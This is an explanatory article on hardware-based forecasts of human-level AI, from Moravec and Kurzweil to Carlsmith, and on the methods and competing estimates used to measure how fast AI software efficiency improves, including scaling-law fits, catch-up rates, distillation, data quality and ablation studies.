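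In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil (2002) recalled that people had disputed his hardware forecast three years earlier, but said the remaining doubts were mostly about software. He proposed to solve the software problem by studying the brain and copying its methods. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay published by Edge, he called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. As evidence he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts's models processed the sound first, a speech recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise.

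Kurzweil also estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, and processor performance per dollar about every year. At those rates, software productivity grows about tenfold in twenty years, and processor performance per dollar about a millionfold. But his software figure measures how much programmers get done, not how many operations their programs need, so multiplying it by the hardware gain can't forecast what a machine will do.

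His example from the market has a related problem. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and when he wrote, $50 bought one with 100,000 words and much better accuracy. The newer program also ran on a far faster computer, so the comparison combines gains from software and hardware, which the swap experiments with chess programs and SAT solvers tried to separate.

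The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. He considered when hardware would match the brain and how neuroscience might provide the software by working out how the brain's parts learn. Both forecasters included software, but they expected it to come from neuroscience at about the time the hardware was ready, so the hardware date looked like a forecast of AI itself.

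The software that arrived came mainly from training large artificial neural networks, which borrow loosely from biology, on text, images and computer code. Engineers did not need detailed models of hundreds of brain regions. Kurzweil was more nearly right in stressing self-organising methods, including neural networks, over rules written by programmers.

### Counting messages instead of calculations

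All these estimates count calculations, but computers often spend most of their time moving data, as Moravec had found with the CM-2. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead estimates how fast information moves within the brain. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network that a computer follows each second. The test has a computer search a huge random network, starting at one point and following every link outward.

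The brain can't run this test either, but it is already a network. AI Impacts, a research group, multiplied its number of connections by how often neurons fire:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 connections × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, the best supercomputer on the test in 2014, reached 0.23 × 10^14, which was already inside the range. Grace (2015) calculated in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that performance at the brain's level would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost would drop to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. She wrote that AI should be replacing well-paid people at that point, if hardware of this kind were enough.

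The method has the advantage that scientists know more about signals between neurons than about what the neurons compute. It still assumes that following one link is worth about as much as one signal in the brain. The two networks also differ: points in the test have 32 links on average, while neurons have several thousand. And a TEPS score depends on software. The test's rules credit a program with all the links in the region it searches, including any it finds a way to skip, so a better search algorithm raises the score of the same machine. (TOP500 forbids Strassen's method to prevent this kind of credit.)

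Prices have probably fallen more slowly than Grace assumed. In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia H100 GPUs led the ranking with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, matching the lowest estimate for the brain would cost about $900 an hour on that cluster, though a smaller system might cost less per TEPS. People were already getting useful programming and writing from language models for far less than $100 an hour, so those tasks did not require this much communication.

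### Enough hardware, necessary hardware and a working program

Hardware is sufficient for a task if some program could do the task on it in time, and necessary if no program could do so on anything less. A capability arrives when someone has a suitable program and can afford to run it. In chess, there was a hardware overhang: PCs were sufficient to play at Kasparov's level years before they had programs that could do it. The capability first arrived on Deep Blue, which was far more powerful than necessary.

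In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) distinguished having enough hardware from having the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, "given the right software", which he warned may be very hard to create. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

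Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between enough and necessary. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge counts the bricks in an old one and finds 100,000. That many is clearly enough, but the count doesn't show how few a better design would need. Showing that a number is necessary requires ruling out every possible design, which is as hard for bridges as it is for algorithms. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods may be close to the most efficient possible and may use most of its resources. If so, the brain would be better evidence of the minimum computation needed, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

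His main method follows the brain's parts. A signal reaches the brain's connections between 10^13 and 10^15 times per second in total, and he allowed from 1 to 100 operations for each. With similar allowances for learning and for how neurons decide to fire, the range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The choice of what the program imitates accounts for much of the spread between forecasters:

| Estimate | Operations per second | What the program has to handle |
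|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | edge and motion detections, scaled up by volume |
| Kurzweil | 2×10^16 | every connection, 200 times a second |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | every signal at every connection, in 5 bits |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | every signal at every connection, plus firing and learning |

Counting parts can also give badly wrong estimates of computing capacity. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the method to Nvidia's V100, a GPU with about 20 billion transistors that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip's real capacity is about 10^14, 200,000 times less. The method could also underestimate capacity if the parts do something more complicated than the method accounts for.

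The retina now looks like a less reliable starting point than it did in 1998. Carlsmith notes that it not only detects edges and movement but also anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when something expected fails to appear. Two recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. However, predicting each signal is harder than detecting edges, and the networks may use more computation than necessary. One of them uses about 2×10^10 operations per second on images 50 pixels wide. An efficient image-recognition program uses about half as many to name the objects in ten images per second, each 224 pixels wide.

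A claim that some hardware is enough "given the right software" is hard to test. A working program would confirm it, but failures cannot refute it, because a better program might exist. The wait for the right software can be long. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A detailed standard model of a neuron takes about a million FLOP/s, so a personal computer from 2000 could have run 302 of them. But researchers did not know what to simulate, and in 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations.

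Running a trained program also takes much less computing than training it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 operations to classify an image, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Ajeya Cotra's later forecasting model, which draws on his estimates, therefore starts from the computing needed for training and includes a term for software.

### The forecasts in 2026

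Moravec's date for the hardware was good. Grace (2015) converted Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS to about 3×10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical relation between the two measures. Nvidia's RTX 4090 GPU went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, or roughly $900 in 1998 money, with a peak rate of about 8×10^13 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. Kurzweil's hardware forecast for the early 2020s failed, because his target of 2×10^16 FLOP/s is about 240 times the GPU's peak rate.

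Even Moravec's success depends on what one compares. He rated computers on ordinary programs, while a GPU gets near its peak speed only on regular work that it can do in parallel. An ordinary desktop processor of 2022 ran at about a million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. He also thought a humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, or one byte for each connection in the brain. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less.

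Llama 3's largest model uses about 810 billion operations to produce one token, so a machine doing 10^14 operations per second could in principle produce about 120 tokens a second. But the model's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is too much to fit in the card's memory. Training the model took 3.8×10^25 operations, which would take the same machine 12,000 years. Moravec foresaw that companies would train programs on large computers and copy the results into cheaper machines. But he suggested factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, and one of those would still need 12 years to train this model.

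Cheap hardware can do more now than it could in 2022, even with the same chip. When the RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale that year, no language model that fitted in its memory could reliably solve competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on the same card, and it solves many such problems and writes working programs. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the card's peak rate in 2022.

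Carlsmith listed three sample tasks that the human brain can do: solving a complicated software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours. AI programs now routinely do the first, and the models behind this autumn's proofs in algorithm theory work well beyond Putnam level. AI programs also review papers, but the quality of their reviews is harder to judge because human reviewers often disagree. These results do not confirm that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain can do, because the strongest models run on many chips at once and Carlsmith's claim covers every task.

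Robotics is the clearest case of hardware reaching the forecast speed without producing the forecast ability. Moravec predicted in 2000 that robots with 5,000 MIPS could handle almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. Desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS within a few years, but in 2010 most home robots on sale were vacuum cleaners. He had been more accurate about which skills would be harder for computers. In 1998 he compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while general housework remains hard for robots.

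The hardware forecasters were also right that much more computing power would make AI far more capable, and that programs would increasingly learn from examples. Moravec reported in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. His forecast was much closer than theirs, although the advance came from data centres with thousands of GPUs rather than from the $1,000 computers on his chart.

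## How fast has AI software improved?

Companies improve AI models partly by training them with more computation and partly through software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. Researchers measure software progress by calculating how much less computation a new method needs to do the same job as an old one.

### Measuring software in units of computing

Suppose a language model trained with method A reaches a certain test score using training compute C, the total number of operations in the training run. If method B reaches the same score with C/f, then B has a compute-equivalent gain of f over A. For example, if A needs 8×10^24 operations to get 60% of the answers right and B needs 2×10^24, the gain is 4.

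The company could instead spend the full 8×10^24 operations on method B. If the gain is the same at every scale, which is not guaranteed, the new model will be as good as one that method A would have produced with 32×10^24 operations. This larger figure is the model's effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. Gains multiply from year to year, so the effects of different yearly rates diverge quickly. After five years, progress at 3× a year is equivalent to 243 times as much computing, and progress at 10× a year to 100,000 times as much.

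Two correct sorting programs produce the same list, so comparing them only requires timing them, but two language models almost never give the same output for every input. Even if both score 60% on a test, they may get different questions right, and one may be much better at something the test leaves out. Researchers therefore compare models at equal performance on a chosen measure, and the gain they find depends on that measure. Some use the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Others use benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as knowledge, mathematics and programming. A company that adds thousands of mathematics problems to its training data may see a large gain on a mathematics benchmark and none at predicting ordinary web pages.

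### A better model from the same amount of computing

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of compute to train. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions on subjects from law to physics, GPT-3 got about 44% right and gpt-oss-20b about 85%, compared with 25% for guessing. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the field by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, uses the MMLU scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The estimate implies software progress of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over five years.

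Better training is only part of the explanation. gpt-oss-20b also does more work per question because it is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Companies train such models by having them attempt many problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that this training gave early reasoning models about a tenfold compute-equivalent gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain, at least on some benchmarks, to the gain from the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models.

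Progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among models without reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Some of this acceleration came from software, but in the same few months companies also began to use much more computing for each answer, and the index does not separate the two effects.

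### Two ways to estimate the yearly rate

One way to measure progress is to fix a score and record the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this using the score of AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 set the record for recognising objects in photographs. They rebuilt popular later models and found that the most efficient one matched AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7× improvement per year.

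The result depends heavily on the score the models must reach. An early model needs only a little more compute than a later one to reach an easy score, so software seems to have contributed little. With a hard score, the early model might need vastly more compute, and software seems to have contributed nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and score could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten.

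The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known relationship between a model's loss and its size:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the data. A bigger model or a longer text lowers the loss, but with diminishing returns. To account for better software, the study assumes that each parameter and each token becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year, so that a model from 2022 performs like a larger one from 2012. The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3× a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14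 months, or about 1.8× to 5.3× a year, but a later calculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

This became the standard figure, although it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything companies do to the model afterwards.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a more basic problem, which is that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good software in any given year. In reality, some have better software than others, and a laboratory may decide how much data to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the formula attributes the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates software progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead without it, the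 formula overestimates progress.

Whitfill simulated this with artificial data in which software improved by 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much the laboratories differ, which nobody outside them knows.

Some evidence suggests that the error in the real study is large. When researchers train models on different amounts of data and keep everything else the same, they get a β of about 0.37, whereas the formula gave about 0.04. The growth rate of software is calculated by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. If the whole estimate were wrong by that much, 3× a year would become about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two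 values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

Later studies also had to deal with models outgrowing most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale by using the overlaps between 38 benchmarks. If two models took the same test, and one of them also took a harder test with a third model, all three can be compared. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

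To separate the effects of software and compute, the study looked at Meta's Llama models. Meta released each generation in several sizes and trained them in much the same way, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points. Among leading models, software added about 0.3 points a year beyond the gains from compute. Based on the Llama results, getting the same gain from compute alone would take about six times as much compute each year.

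The estimate of how much ability extra compute adds came from only 12 models. The estimated rate of software improvement is 5× a year using only the first Llama generation, 4× using only Llama 2, and 20× using only Llama 3.1. Extra compute added less ability in the Llama 3.1 generation, so the calculation attributes more of everyone's progress to software. The study found no clear reason for the difference.

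In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute returned to the older method of tracking the least compute needed to reach a given score. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 in an average weighted by his own judgement of which lines were most reliable.

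These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the models that got there first. Scher himself expected catch-up of 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

One commenter on the post objected that the results came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some capability level, the next model to reach it seems like a bigger improvement than it is. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median was still 16×, and the weighted average fell to 44×. The commenter accepted that the two models were not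 the main cause of the results, but still considered the method unreliable because its estimates for different capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year.

The critic's point about wasteful models applies to some of the lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week after Grok 3, reached the same level with far less estimated compute, but Scher notes that nobody had made that much software progress in a week. GPT-5 similarly matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. In a review, Ho points out that this rate would compound to 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. Cases like these affect the median less than the average, so the median of 16× summarizes Scher's data better. Scher and the critic disagreed less about the future than about the method. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek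 model, and the critic forecast a 13-fold fall.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) helps explain why the two methods give such different answers. The researchers fitted a formula to 809 models and let each major developer have its own level of efficiency, which removes part of the problem that Whitfill described. Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the earliest group of models, centred on spring 2023, and the latest, centred on late 2024, or about 3.5× a year.

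Individual models varied far more than this. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Anyone who tracks only the models that needed the least compute is picking from the top of that range, and the more models there are to choose from, the more extreme the pick will be. In the same data, the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

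Progress in running models is easier to observe because companies publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between companies. The study therefore looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left software progress of about 3× a year.

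Ho reviewed most of this evidence in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining. He gave an 80% chance that the rate was between 2× and 50×. He would not defend any particular number, but he thought it was probably not a coincidence that such different methods all gave estimates of several times a year.

The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. It describes how much more the same amount of computing can do each year on tasks that AI can already do. Tadepalli combined one estimate for running models, about 3.2× a year, with three for training. The result is lower than Ho's partly because it leaves out new tasks that better software makes possible.

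| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | training, image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pretraining, predicting text | about 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | training, many benchmarks | 6× |
| *The Price of Progress* | running open models | about 3× |
| Scher | training, catching up with earlier models | 16× to 60× |
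| Mertens and colleagues | training, progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× |
| Ho's review | all training, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Tadepalli | mainly running models, fixed tasks | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) |

The catch-up figures are the right ones for estimating when a small company will be able to copy today's best model. For the average developer, 3× to 6× a year fits the evidence better. Official bodies have stayed near the lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study.

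### What should the estimates count?

After pretraining, a company post-trains the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Few companies publish how much compute this takes. Estimates of software progress that cover only pretraining are too low because they miss the gains from reasoning. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high because the scores reflect post-training but the compute figures mostly leave it out, which makes recent models look more efficient than they were. If a model took 10 units of compute for pretraining and 5 for post-training, counting only the 10 makes it look 1.5 times as efficient as it was. Scher believed post-training added less than 10% to the compute used for most of the models he studied, although Grok 4 was an exception. The share has probably grown since, as companies have put more into reasoning.

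Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to use. As a check on his trend, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the training compute. But each answer was more expensive, because the price per token was about the same and the newer model wrote many more tokens. Comparing only training compute would show a tenfold gain and miss this price increase.

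Benchmark scores can also rise faster than ability. Developers know which tests people will use to judge their models, and they may train on similar questions. The test questions can also end up in the training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but hardly anyone needs it, so the change is mostly a real improvement. Benchmarks exaggerate that improvement because they test exactly the skills the newer model was trained on. Ho lowers his estimate to account for this, but only slightly, because models do carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

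#### Who pays for the teacher?

Distillation affects the figures more. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce training material for a smaller one, the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute.

The gain from distillation depends on whether researchers count the teacher's training. If they count only the student's, the gain looks like about 33×. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If training BERT took 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT took 3, the two together took 103, so anyone starting from nothing would have used less compute by training only BERT. If one teacher has 20 students, each student's share of the teacher's training is 5 units, so each takes 8 units in total and the gain is 12.5×.

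Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to know what a developer can do with a given amount of compute. Scher included them, reasoning that developers who want to catch up will use any existing model they can get. Both choices suit their purposes. Distillation helps more developers reach a level that someone has already reached, but it does not by itself let the leading developer go further with the same compute. Distilled models are hard to identify in practice because companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

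Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that running a model of a given quality has become cheaper mainly because small models are trained on the outputs of better large models. If he is right, the price will keep falling 3× a year only if someone keeps training bigger and better models.

#### Counting the same gain twice

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that software and efficiency gains together came to about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure partly double-counts gains in utilisation. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak rate. It buys twice as many, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the code to bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes the training program 1.5 times faster. This is real software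 progress, but the company ends up performing only twice as many operations per second as it did at the start. An outsider who multiplies the doubling of chips by the software gain of 1.5 would calculate a threefold increase, which is 50% too high.

Estimates based on the number of operations performed avoid this error, but they leave out engineers' improvements to utilisation. Utilisation can't keep growing for long, since it cannot exceed 100%. A company that starts at 40% can improve by a factor of at most 2.5.

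### Better algorithms or better data?

At 10× a year, software would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2's release in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3's almost six years later. Both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the changes in their design could account for that much improvement. He suggests two explanations: some improvements save more compute in bigger training runs, and much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

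Millidge argued in 2025 that better data was an important source of progress. Early language models learned from barely sorted web pages. Developers now filter the pages, choose the mixture of subjects, pay experts to write examples and generate artificial text to teach the skills they want. Surge AI, which supplies such material, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Millidge thought that the basic design of models and training methods had changed little between 2022 and 2024, and his essay proposed experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

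In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran a swap experiment like the ones with SAT solvers and chess programs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. This separates the effects of the recipe and the text, which historically changed together.

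In the largest training runs, which used 10^19 operations, changing only the text from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12. Changing only the recipe gave a gain of 3.7. Changing both gave a gain of about 15, or 1.57× a year, rather than the 44 that would result if the two gains multiplied, so each change saves less compute when the other is already in place.

The gain from data also depends on the test, which consisted of fairly easy questions in English, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored lower than those trained on the older text from 2019. Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile's specialised material is little help with such questions. The ranking might have been different on a programming test. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to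 matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

The benefit of better recipes may be larger than a factor of 3.7. Many changes to model design keep training stable or make it fit in memory as the model grows. They save few operations in a small run, but a large run might fail without them.

#### A race with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text. Everyone uses the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the fastest program wins. When the contest began in 2024, training took 45 minutes. By February 2026 the record was 95.2 seconds, a 28-fold improvement. *Aster* (2026) describes how an AI system of that name set this record by taking 1.6 seconds off the previous one. Some of the contest's ideas have proved useful elsewhere.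 The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with Muon, a method from the speedrun for adjusting a model's parameters.

Hans Gundlach, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the records to find out whether the winners performed fewer operations or got more operations per second from the chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he had AI models estimate the number of operations from the contest's logs. Nearly all of the improvement came from performing fewer operations, while more operations per second and all other factors together contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

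However, the starting program already used the chips well, so there was little left to gain. To estimate earlier gains, Gundlach looked at the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model, which was about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the model for $672. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 in this drop, and fewer operations account for a factor of about 3. That leaves a factor of a little over 2 for better utilisation, but the 2019 cost and compute estimates are so rough that the true figure could be close to 1 or several times larger.

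Gundlach estimates the speedrun's rate of progress at about 1.6× a year by treating the starting program as 2019 software, because it trained a model like GPT-2, and spreading the improvement over the seven years to 2026. Spreading it over the two years of the contest instead gives more than 5× a year. Neither figure is clearly right, because some of the winning ideas existed before 2024 and others are tricks that work only for this model and this target.

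The speedrun can't measure the gain from better data, so Gundlach estimated it roughly from Karpathy's work. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 model after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens, while the original had probably processed about 100 billion. Gundlach guesses that text quality alone accounted for a factor of two to four of this roughly tenfold reduction, and that the rest came from having more text and using it better. OpenAI had a small collection in 2019 and went through it ten times or more, and a model learns less from each repetition. With a larger collection of the same quality, OpenAI could have avoided much of that waste.

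By early 2026, the cost of training a model to match GPT-2 had fallen to $73, about 600 times less than in 2019. Byrnes suggests one plausible split of this drop: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that suits the hardware better and 8 from better data. The three software factors multiply to 100, or about 1.9× a year over seven years, compared with the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured.

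These experiments are more trustworthy than estimates from past models in one respect, because the researchers or contestants knew exactly what had changed. But they all used small models and left out most post-training. Training Llama 3's largest model took almost four million times as many operations as the biggest runs in Patel and Han's experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that small runs reveal only a fraction of the gains that others had estimated for large ones.

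## Do AI software gains depend on bigger machines?

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. They calculated that this rate amounts to a 22,000-fold improvement in software between 2014 and 2023, but they called the figure a naive extrapolation and had not seen even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Their formula applies the same yearly improvement to every model, whether training took a day on one chip or months on thousands. If newer methods reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs, part of the 22,000-fold improvement is due to the growth of the runs.

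In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the figure by measuring how much compute each of the period's main inventions saved. They trained small models with and without those inventions and compared the results.

### An older and a newer design

The biggest of these inventions was the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer uses attention to relate each token directly to the ones before it, so it does not have to compress a long passage into one summary. It can also process all the tokens of a passage at once during training, which suits parallel hardware (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). However, the computation needed for attention grows with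 the square of the passage's length.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Their paper also popularized scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. In their formula for compute, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

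### Changing one part at a time

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes one component of a working model, or swaps it for an older version, and retrains the model. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| What the newer version changes | Compute-equivalent gain |
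|---|---|
| Rescales the model's internal numbers before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Uses AdamW instead of plain gradient descent to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Marks the position of each token by rotation | 1.44× |
| Uses a different function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Shrinks the adjustments on a different schedule during training | under 1.05× |

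These gains do not multiply. When the researchers put four components back to roughly their 2017 versions, efficiency fell by 1.33×, while multiplying their separate losses gives 3.55×. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×. The switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both figures, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the later components.

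Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model are adapted to each other. They compare this to a modern car with a Ford Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T. Someone who swapped only the engine would overestimate how much engines have contributed to better cars. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7× for the four components and 5.9× for the whole step.

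Either way, the tested inventions saved less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for other improvements are about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. All these savings multiply to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Changing the size of the run

The researchers then trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text. For each design, they separately tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the largest runs used roughly 10^17 operations.

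No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which they put at 1.9. Above that floor, the Transformer's loss fell as compute to the power of −0.093 and the LSTM's as compute to the power of −0.067. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times less. (The second figure already involves some extrapolation, because by the fitted curve an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 operations to get that low, more than any of them received.)

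The other inventions had little effect on the slope. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and switching between AdamW and plain gradient descent hardly changed the slope either.

### Why the gain grows

The growing advantage follows from the two slopes. Suppose that, above the floor, the old method's loss is A × C^(−α) and the new method's is B × C^(−β), where C is compute and β is larger than α. Let f be the compute-equivalent gain, so the new method matches the old one's result with C/f:

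A × C^(−α) = B × (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The first factor is a constant. If the slopes are equal, the second factor is always 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with C, even though neither method has changed.

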